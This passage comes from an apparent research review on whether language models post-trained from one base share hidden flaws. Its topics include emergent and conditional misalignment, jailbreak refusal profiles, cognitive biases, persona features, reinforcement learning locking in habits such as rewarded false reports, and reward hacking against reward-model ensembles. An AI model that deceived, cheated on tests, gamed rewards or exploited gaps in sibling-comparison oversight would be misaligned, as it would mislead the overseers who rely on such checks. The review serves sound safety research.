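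Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed this advice with 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. For each seed, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", three times each. Another model scored each copy's 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. They measured emergent misalignment as the secure-code copy's average score minus the insecure-code copy's. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the kind of code made no difference.

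| Model | Gap with first seed | Gap with second seed | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < .001) | +4.42 (p < .001) | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < .001) | +1.21 (p < .001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = .051) | +2.06 (p < .001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = .205) | +2.29 (p = .010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = .192) | +1.00 (p < .001) | One seed |
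| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = .057) | −0.37 (p = .038) | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.22 (p = .287) | +0.18 (p = .387) | Neither |

Of the 12 models, two were misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and six with neither. The remaining model has a result for only one seed. Three of the five models that showed the effect therefore showed it in one run but not the other, which looks like strong support for the first premise.

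However, a significant result with one seed and a nonsignificant result with the other does not establish that the two runs differ. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the usual threshold of .05 with one seed (p = .051) and passed it easily with the other. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.5 for the first gap. If the second gap is about as precise, a difference of 1.07 or more between them would arise by chance around 14% of the time. More generally, if a test detects a real effect half the time, half of all pairs of runs would give one significant and one nonsignificant result, even if the seed made no difference.

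By the same calculation, the strongest evidence of a difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. The gap between its insecure-code and secure-code copies changed sign between seeds, and chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.5% of the time. This result deserves less weight because it is the most striking of several comparisons. The gaps are also small, and a change in either copy could equally have caused the difference.

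The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested saved copies from the roughly 40 steps of training and looked for the last one with no significant gap. For Qwen3-235B this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. At step 24, a developer comparing the two runs would have found a significant gap in only one of them. By the end both were misaligned, so this difference had disappeared. Developers may therefore want to compare siblings during training as well as at the end.

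Seeds probably matter most when the training data only weakly promote a flaw. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, which is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm and safety. All 12 became misaligned, compared with 7 of the 23 combinations of model and seed for insecure code.

The larger surveys of this effect do not measure variation between seeds. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and 13 datasets, and finds no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility. Schreiber and Goldstein did find such a link, with consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion weights. The newer study did not repeat its 104 combinations of model and dataset with different seeds, because of the compute required, so some of the differences it reports between models may be differences between runs.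 It also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Two siblings with the same total score could therefore have different flaws, which an overseer who compared only the totals would miss.

### Changing the schedule or the data format

Other experiments on emergent misalignment keep the task the same and slightly vary the training recipe. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn a harmful narrow task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to push the model towards a different solution.

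They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the training data better and was better aligned. The largest such advantage was small and shrank as they added test questions, which suggests that much of it was noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are all misaligned. In either case, siblings would share the same flaw. The result is evidence of low path dependence, but only for one model and one dataset.

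The format of the data has a much larger effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports significant drops in misalignment from rewriting requests for advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, without altering the content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise finds that misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. These results fit the objection about deliberate changes, since runs that give similar results under several schedules can still diverge after a change that looks cosmetic. A developer who wants siblings to differ in their flaws may therefore do better to reformat the data than to change the seed.

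### A flaw that appeared with every seed

An informal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant from Alibaba, produced a flaw that the seed hardly affected. The flaw was conditional misalignment, which is what the paper *Conditional misalignment* calls misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. The experimenter was trying to create a conditionally misaligned model, but the model that showed the flaw was the control, which was the ordinary Qwen assistant fine-tuned on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

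The cue was included by accident. If a conversation has no system prompt, Qwen's software adds a default one that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", so all 10,000 training examples started with this sentence. The experimenter later asked the models 26 questions with and without the sentence, and repeated the whole fine-tuning with two more seeds.

| Model | Misaligned answers with the sentence | Misaligned answers without it |
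|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first seed | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second seed | 5.20% | 1.05% |
| Fine-tuned, third seed | 5.36% | 1.68% |

When the sentence is present, the three siblings differ by less than half a percentage point, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the problem. Comparing any of them with the original assistant would have, as it would have for Fraser and colleagues' models.

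The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The experimenter wrote 18 of the 26 questions, and three questions accounted for almost half of the difference between the two conditions. The rates also leave out incoherent answers, which were more common with the sentence present. If we count every answer, the first seed's rates are 3.5% and 1.9%. It is also unclear why harmless conversations had this result. Some of them may contain poor advice, or the fine-tuning may have undone part of Qwen's earlier safety training. Either cause would be the same in every run. A developer who replaced the conversations might still keep the flaw's cue, because the software would add the same sentence to the new ones.

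More formal work supports this. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines this kind of effect in four models and three tasks, but it reports averages over three seeds, which can't show whether the individual runs differed. *Conditional misalignment* also used at least three seeds for its mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for a coding format and almost never otherwise.

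On some individual questions, the rate rose and then fell as the share of insecure code grew. To check whether this was noise, the researchers trained six models at each of three mixtures, and the peaks and troughs remained clearly separate. So even an odd detail of behaviour can come from the data and recur across seeds.

### What two or three seeds can establish

Most of these studies used two or three seeds per setup, which is enough to show that a behaviour can vary but not that it doesn't. If a flaw appears in three runs out of three, the 95% lower limit on its frequency is only about 37%, because a flaw with that frequency would appear in all three runs 5% of the time. The Qwen result is therefore consistent with a flaw that appears in fewer than half of all runs. By the same calculation, a flaw absent from three runs could still appear in up to 63% of all runs.

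Rare flaws are even harder to catch. If one run in ten has a flaw, two siblings will differ on it 18% of the time, three will differ 27% of the time, and five 41%. These figures assume that the tests reveal the flaw whenever it is present.

Three runs are also too few to estimate the size of the variation precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates a standard deviation between seeds of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. A developer with that estimate couldn't tell whether a 10-point difference between two new siblings was routine or a reason to investigate.

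This evidence is also hard to apply to hidden flaws, because researchers induced most of the emergent misalignment with data chosen to make the models misbehave, and they knew roughly what to look for. Data that consistently reward one kind of bad behaviour push every run in the same direction, so these experiments may understate how much accidental flaws vary. They may also overstate it, since insecure code makes many models only borderline cases, in which chance can affect the result. Settling the question would require many complete post-training runs from one base, including reinforcement learning, with tests for flaws that nobody had planted.

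## Flaws inherited from the shared base

Disagreement among models post-trained from the same base cannot reveal a flaw that they all inherit from it. To find out how much of their behaviour the models inherit, researchers have to vary the base as well as the post-training seed and measure how much more the resulting models differ.

### Refusals in 150 small models

Chang and colleagues made this comparison for refusals, using DataDecide, a public collection of small language models. DataDecide has three base models for each of 25 data recipes (selections of pretraining text). The three differ only in the pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. The team post-trained each of the 75 bases with two post-training seeds, which gave 150 models with about a billion weights each. Every model went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples,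 and then direct preference optimisation, with no reinforcement learning.

They gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards, and sampled 20 responses to each. A separate judge model decided which responses were refusals. The non-refusal rate for a prompt is the share of responses that were not refusals, leaving out incoherent ones. A model's profile is its rates on all the prompts, and two models that fail on the same prompts have highly correlated profiles.

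Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would have a measured correlation below 1. Spearman's correction removes the effect of this sampling noise:

corrected r = r / √(ρₐρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between models a and b, and ρₐ and ρ_b are their reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation we would expect between two measurements of its profile. To estimate it, Chang and colleagues split the 20 responses to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two profiles. A profile based on ten responses per prompt is noisier than one based on 20, so they converted this correlation, h, to 2h/(1 + h). If h is 0.90, the reliability is 0.947, and two models with this reliability and a measured correlation of 0.93 have a corrected correlation of 0.98.

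| What the two models share, besides the post-training recipe | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The base model (siblings) | 0.984 |
| The pretraining data, but not the pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining data nor the base | 0.779 |

Models that shared a base had the highest correlation in all 25 data recipes. Switching to another base trained on the same text lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032.

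If we treat each profile as a sum of independent parts, we can convert these correlations into shares of variance. By that calculation, 77.9% of the variation from prompt to prompt is common to all 150 models, 3.2% depends on the data recipe, 17.3% on the particular pretraining run and 1.6% on the post-training seed. Comparing siblings can reveal only the 1.6%, which is about 7% of what distinguishes these models from one another.

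The large common part is partly unsurprising, because all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail against the strongest jailbreaks. To check whether siblings share anything more specific, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. They subtracted the average effect of each request and each template, which left each model's response to particular combinations. The correlation between siblings exceeded the correlation between models from different pretraining runs by 0.210 before the subtraction and by 0.525 after it. Siblings therefore share weaknesses to particular combinations as well as to the strongest jailbreaks.

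The profiles are distinctive enough to identify the base. For each of the 75 bases, the researchers took one sibling's profile and searched for the closest match among 75 profiles, one from each base. They found the other sibling every time, and they still found it 98% of the time when they used just 50 randomly chosen prompts. A similar search for the data recipe succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases.

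### Pretraining the same base again

The pretraining seed alone does not explain why siblings agree. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the bases twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and order of text. Graphics processors don't always do parallel calculations in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a separate test, runs set up this way had slightly different weights after the first step. By the end of pretraining, the first of the two new bases was 94% as far from the original as bases with different seeds are from each other.

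After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. With the same data recipe, it was 0.814 for bases with different seeds and 0.985 for siblings. Sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the text made no detectable difference. So siblings fail on the same prompts because they share the finished weights, and a developer cannot predict those prompts from the seed or the list of pretraining data. Chang and colleagues also cite a study in which bases that shared all but the last 1% of their pretraining refused differently after identical post-training.

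Different safety data might have given a different result. For one data recipe, the team replaced the safety examples in fine-tuning with an equal number from other public collections and post-trained the three bases again. Siblings still had a higher correlation than models from different bases, by 0.178 compared with 0.175 before. However, both models in each pair had the same safety data, so the test did not measure how much siblings would disagree if their safety data differed.

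### Which prompts a model fails on and how often it fails

Correlation does not depend on the overall level of the rates. If one sibling's non-refusal rate were five points higher than the other's on every prompt, the correlation between their rates would still be 1. Siblings can therefore fail on the same prompts but differ in how often they fail. When Chang and colleagues analysed the overall rate separately, the post-training seed mattered more.

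| Source of the difference between models | Which prompts they fail on | How often they fail overall |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 14% | 49% |
| Base model within its data recipe | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

The percentages for which prompts the models fail on come from the correlations above, excluding the part common to all models. The percentages for the overall failure rate are the researchers' own estimates and are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 11% to 37% for the post-training seed and 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

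A single model's overall rate typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the average for its data recipe. If the shares in the table apply to this figure, the post-training seed contributes about 2 points, and a difference of 3 points between two siblings would be ordinary. A developer could therefore compare siblings and learn that one has somewhat weaker safeguards than another. This helps when the developer already has a test for the behaviour, but much less when a flaw appears only on prompts nobody has thought to test, because the siblings are likely to fail on those prompts together.

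One practical benefit of sharing a base is that a failure found in one sibling usually applies to the others. On the 10% of prompts where one model failed most often, its sibling failed 99.4% as often. A model from another pretraining run on the same text failed 93.1% as often on those prompts, so many of the worst failures would remain even with a different base.

The largest models in the study had a billion weights, which is small for an assistant. For the same data recipe, the difference between siblings and models from other bases was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. This is too little evidence to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Reinforcement learning might also change the result.

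The judge made many mistakes: it put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but a check of its decisions lowered the estimate to 27.8%. If it repeats mistakes on siblings' similar responses, it makes the siblings look more alike than they are. To test for this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The correlation between siblings exceeded the correlation between models from different bases by 0.156 with the hand labels and by 0.203 with the judge's labels, so the judge probably exaggerated the effect but did not create it.

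All these results concern refusals, including wrongful refusals, which the researchers measured with 1,774 harmless prompts. For one data recipe, the correlation on these prompts was 0.988 between siblings and 0.851 between models from different pretraining runs. A model's base therefore also seems to be the main influence on which harmless requests it wrongly refuses.

### Swapping the instruction data

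Itzhak and colleagues tested a different set of flaws and changed the post-training data as well as the seed. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement first studied in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To measure it, they asked a model how much of a resource to allocate, both directly and after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the two answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means the reverse of the usual human bias.

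One study used two bases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction data. The resulting assistants had opposite biases in some cases, including the certainty effect (a preference for sure outcomes over better but uncertain ones) and belief bias on valid arguments (the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable).

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
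|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The researchers then also fine-tuned each base on the other's instruction data, a method they call cross-tuning, with three seeds for each combination. On the certainty effect and belief bias in valid arguments, most models built on OLMo kept their negative scores and most models built on T5 kept their positive ones. If the biases came from the instruction data, the scores should have changed with it.

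To compare all 32 biases at once, they asked whether the models formed tighter groups when sorted by base or by instruction data. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, it compares the average distance to other models in its own group, a, with the average distance to models in the other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Sorting the models by base gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random sorting. Only the score for base was statistically significant. Using scores for individual scenarios instead of one score per bias gave 0.066 for base and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were significant, so the instruction data did have some effect.

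All these scores are low. On average, models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than models with the same base. The base therefore has more influence on these biases than the instruction data, but it determines them less closely than it determines which jailbreaks work in Chang and colleagues' models. Some scores also rose from near zero to much higher with a different seed, so comparing siblings would have revealed some of these biases.

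OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the base's influence may come partly from those rather than from pretraining text. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, which may preserve more of the base's behaviour than full fine-tuning does. LoRA is a less likely explanation, though, because they found the same grouping by base in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned.

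Testing the base can miss a flaw that later appears in every sibling. In the table, both bases scored near zero on belief bias in valid arguments before fine-tuning, yet the base largely determined the direction of the bias that fine-tuning brought out. This fits Itzhak and colleagues' idea of a latent bias.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, which varied with the seed in some models and hardly at all in others, also seems to depend on something already in the model before the harmful fine-tuning. To predict which questions would get harmful answers after fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations, or internal activity, of Qwen models reading each question beforehand. They then used a simple statistical model to predict each question's later alignment score from those activations. According to their slides, the predictions explained between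 22% and 52% of the variation between questions. On a 100-point scale, the typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller than that of guessing the average score.

The predictions worked with activations from the base model as well as from the assistant Alibaba made from it. However, the activations reflect what each question is about, and some subjects may lead to harmful answers in any model, so the result doesn't show that the misbehaviour is specific to this base. In a more direct comparison, the base's own scores on the questions correlated only weakly with the scores after harmful fine-tuning. The correlation was about 0.3, which accounts for only 9% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues also point out that different harmful datasets produce misalignment on different questions, which wouldn't happen if the starting model alone determined the outcome.

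Two other studies intervened on the model's internals, which gives stronger evidence of cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that correspond to badly behaved personas. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but they may come from earlier post-training instead of the base, because the researchers started with a model that had already been post-trained as an assistant.

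*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks in pretraining text for the origin of persona features linked to emergent misalignment. The researchers examined four open models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched the features responsible for the misalignment, and mostly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

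Pretraining can apparently teach a network what a malicious character is like without making the assistant behave like one. All models post-trained from the same base inherit that knowledge, and post-training determines whether they act on it. As long as none of them does, comparing their answers will not reveal it.

### Reinforcement learning and habits from pretraining

The experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the model's first attempts are also things the base already does, even though learning from its own attempts may seem more likely to create new behaviour. To study this, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models on mathematical text they had chosen. The text included worked problems from three collections, each with a recognisable format. Two gave solutions as code in different styles,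 and one gave them in ordinary language. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The reward did not depend on the format, but the models soon gave almost all their answers in one of the three, usually the one in which the base had been most accurate. One base wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of a collection called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of another, TinyGSM. Reinforcement learning made TinyGSM's style dominant. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base started with about the same proportions as before. This time, reinforcement learning made OpenMathInstruct1's style dominant, even though the base was more accurate in TinyGSM's style, and the model's overall accuracy fell.

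Model size also affected which format won out. Models with 150 million weights usually settled on TinyGSM's code, while models with a billion weights tended to settle on ordinary language. In one of the larger models, ordinary language was the least common format at the start. Zhao and colleagues studied only small models and mathematics. Their comparisons vary the pretraining mixture, model size and algorithm, leaving open whether siblings with different reinforcement learning seeds would settle on the same format.

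If reinforcement learning treats bad habits in the same way, a habit rare in the base could become common in every sibling. The dishonest sibling described earlier acquired its habit because a false report happened to earn a reward. Whether such an accident makes siblings differ depends on how often the base produces false reports. Suppose, for simplicity, that one rewarded false report establishes the habit and that each training run includes 10,000 tasks in which a false report would earn a reward.

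| Base's rate of false reports | Chance that a run produces at least one | Chance that two siblings differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

Two siblings are likely to differ only if the base would make roughly one false report per training run. If false reports are much more common than that, all the siblings will pick up the habit. Longer training makes this more likely. For example, if the base makes one false report in 10,000 tasks, siblings trained on 10,000 tasks may differ, but practically all siblings trained on 100,000 tasks would acquire the habit.

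### Attempts to plant a disposition before post-training

To test whether post-training removes what a base has learned, researchers have given bases a known disposition and measured how much of it remains afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The researchers tested the models with questions about high-stakes situations, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action.

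On the main set of questions, the base trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the base trained on additional text about well-behaved AI and 51% for the one trained on additional text about badly behaved AI. All four bases then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model from the ordinary-text base still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose base was trained on text about good behaviour. Tice and colleagues appear to have pretrained only one model of each kind, so some of this 25-point difference could be chance, though probably not all of it.

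The good disposition therefore survived post-training in a way that the bad one did not. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when the base represents it clearly. They also found that adding such documents in other ways left a lasting increase in misalignment, so a planted flaw can persist or fade depending on how the base acquires it.

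OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up this work with a larger model and reinforcement learning. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and gave the third no extra documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions.

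On multiple-choice questions like those in the earlier study, the three models differed in the expected order, though by less than before. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored similarly on most of the conversational tests, and the latter did better on one test. All three models had about the same average score on agentic tests, which included programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning affected alignment in these conversational and agentic tests more than the earlier documents did.

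This is the best evidence that long post-training can outweigh a disposition in the base, but it covers only one kind of planted disposition. The documents totaled about 340 million tokens, roughly a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used, and the model read them only after ordinary pretraining. A tendency that the base learns from billions of ordinary documents might be harder to remove. The researchers also left out safety training, which makes the effect of reinforcement learning easier to isolate but the models less like finished assistants.

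Even if reinforcement learning removes the base's influence, comparing siblings may not reveal more hidden flaws, because rewards that make models with different starting dispositions converge may make siblings converge too.

### An older result from BERT

In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning seeds could matter more than pretraining seeds. They pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each network five times, giving 50 models per size for each task. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, models that shared a pretrained network disagreed on 7.2% to 8.6% of the questions. Models from different pretraining seeds disagreed on 10.1% to 10.7%, so most of the disagreement remained when models shared a pretrained network.

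They also divided the average error on each question into three parts:

error = bias² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance

Here, bias² is the squared error of the average result over all seeds, much like an ensemble's pooled error. For the largest model, bias² was 0.111, pretraining variance was 0.007 and fine-tuning variance was 0.043. Across tasks, fine-tuning variance was two to eight times pretraining variance, and the ratio was higher in larger models. In Chang and colleagues' profiles, by contrast, the base accounts for about eleven times as much of the variation as the post-training seed.

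The kind of behaviour tested probably explains much of the difference. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on labelled answers for the task they tested, so fine-tuning strongly influenced every answer. They also recorded only one result per model, correct or incorrect, and a tiny change in the model can reverse a borderline answer. Chang and colleagues averaged 20 responses and tested jailbreaks kept out of the training data. Even with BERT, the relative influence of pretraining and fine-tuning depends on what researchers measure, since the pretraining seed explained 30% of the variance in gender stereotyping on one of D'Amour and colleagues' tasks.

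Zhong and colleagues' figures also support sibling comparison less than they appear to. Siblings share a pretrained network, so their disagreement reflects only the variance from fine-tuning. For the largest BERT model, that variance is 0.043 out of a total error of 0.161, or about 27%. Comparing siblings would not reveal the other 73%, although some of it comes from test questions with wrong or disputed labels.

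### Which flaws siblings probably inherit

The evidence for inheritance is strongest for gaps in safety training, meaning the requests that a model wrongly accepts or refuses. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern across 25 data recipes, and a second set of safety data did not change it. A developer should expect small models post-trained from the same base without reinforcement learning to share most of these gaps.

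Sibling models probably inherit their cognitive biases partly from the base. The base influences the direction of these biases more than the instruction data does, but their size varies enough between seeds for some to show up as disagreement. Siblings probably also share the features behind emergent misalignment, but they won't necessarily all misbehave, because that also depends on the post-training data.

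Researchers do not know whether siblings inherit broader dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive users, cheat on tasks or seek power. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that such dispositions can survive supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, while OpenAI's results suggest that reinforcement learning can outweigh them. Separating the base's contribution from chance would require post-training several bases several times each with a full course of reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments did.

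Hidden flaws may be more likely than commonly studied ones to come from the base. Developers tend to train against the problems they test for, so post-training has often not targeted a flaw that no test has found. Whatever the base learned about that behaviour is then most likely to survive in every sibling. The main exception is behaviour that post-training rewards by mistake, which siblings can share without inheriting it from the base.

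## Reward models: a tested case of shared errors

Post-training can reward bad behaviour by mistake because the reward model that scores an assistant's answers makes errors. Researchers have tried to catch these errors by training several reward models from one base and comparing their scores. This is a smaller-scale version of comparing whole assistants post-trained from one base, and researchers have tested it far more.

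Reward models suit such a test well. The siblings all score the same answers, so their disagreement is the difference between their scores. Training an assistant to earn high scores also pushes it towards answers that the reward model overrates, which reveals errors that ordinary tests miss. Researchers can then check those answers with a much larger reward model.

### How optimisation finds the errors

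A reward model gives each answer a score r. When it learns from people's choices between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between their scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model expects people to prefer A 73% of the time.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as the reward, and a penalty, weighted by a number λ, usually keeps the assistant close to its starting behaviour. Both methods can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't get better. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in 100. In best-of-n sampling, a batch of 64 answers will contain at least one overrated answer 47%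 of the time, and the developer will probably keep that one.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues separated the effect of the base from that of fine-tuning. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights). The five bases of each size differed only in the pretraining seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every base five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models at each size.

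The first two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. Their reward models learned from human preferences. The third task was writing news summaries that contained nothing the article didn't support. Its reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

On held-out data, the 25 models were almost indistinguishable. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpful replies and 91.3% for factual consistency, with standard deviations of less than one percentage point. But the models differed once they had to choose among many new answers, so this is another case of underspecification.

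To measure the difference, Eisenstein and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies, then had the other models score its choice. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, compares the drop in score when siblings judge the choice with the drop when models from different bases judge it.

| Task and size | Score from the model that chose | Score from its siblings | Score from models with other bases | Share of the drop that siblings reveal |
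|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |
| Replies, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 36% |
| Replies, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 48% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 59% |

In every row, the siblings overrated each other's choices compared with models from other bases. Between the smallest and largest models, this gap fell from 0.23 to 0.13 points for replies but rose from 0.21 to 0.28 for summaries, so it did not close with size. It grew with the amount of selection. For the largest summary models, it was 0.09 points with two candidates and 0.28 with 64.

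Larger siblings did reveal a larger share of the drop. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar pattern in next-word prediction, where the visible part of the error also became a larger share of the total. But the percentages in the table are upper estimates of the share of the real error that siblings reveal, because models from different bases can also make the same mistakes.

The largest reward models from the same base chose the same summary out of 64 in only 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models from different bases. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more about how to rank the assistant's summaries, especially when the penalty was weak and the models had different bases. An overseer who compared the reward models only on ordinary answers would therefore have underestimated how much they differed.

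### Turning disagreement into caution

An ensemble of reward models needs a rule for combining its members' scores into one. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum. Combining scores this way requires a common zero point, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. One model could therefore add 10 points to every answer to a prompt without changing its predictions, which would make the median or minimum meaningless. To prevent this, the researchers added a small term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

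The rules differ in how they treat an answer that only one member likes. Suppose five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member overrates it | 2.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| All members rate it correctly | 0.4 from each | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All members overrate it | 1.5 from each | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

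If the developer has only the first two answers, the mean picks the overrated one and the other rules pick the sound one. The median ignores the single high score, and subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, but it can reject a good answer that one member underrates. With the third answer included, every rule picks the answer that all five models overrate.

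Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these rules are special cases of one formula. For k members with scores rᵢ, it is:

combined score = −β ln[(1/k) Σ e^(−rᵢ/β)]

When β is very large, this gives the mean, and as β approaches zero it gives the minimum. For values in between, the first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, and the variance term penalizes disagreement. But if every member gives the same score r, the formula returns r for any β. Lowering β to be more cautious therefore doesn't help against an error that all the members make equally.

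Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five members. Their win rate is how often a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, preferred the chosen answer to one from the assistant before optimisation. With the largest reward models, the mean rule and 64 candidate summaries, the win rate was 90% for ensembles whose members had different bases, 87.3% for ensembles of siblings and 85.3% for single models. Siblings therefore gained 2.0 points over a single model, while members with different bases gained 4.7. For helpful replies, the gains were 2.6 and 3.7 points. The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. For summaries from the ensembles with different bases, all four rules gave win rates between 88.3% and 90%.

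Separate bases helped more clearly in reinforcement learning, which moves the assistant further from its starting point. On the helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's score from 1.43 to −0.35 for single reward models. With the mean rule, the score fell from 1.50 to 0.04 for siblings, but only from 1.51 to 1.22 for models with different bases.

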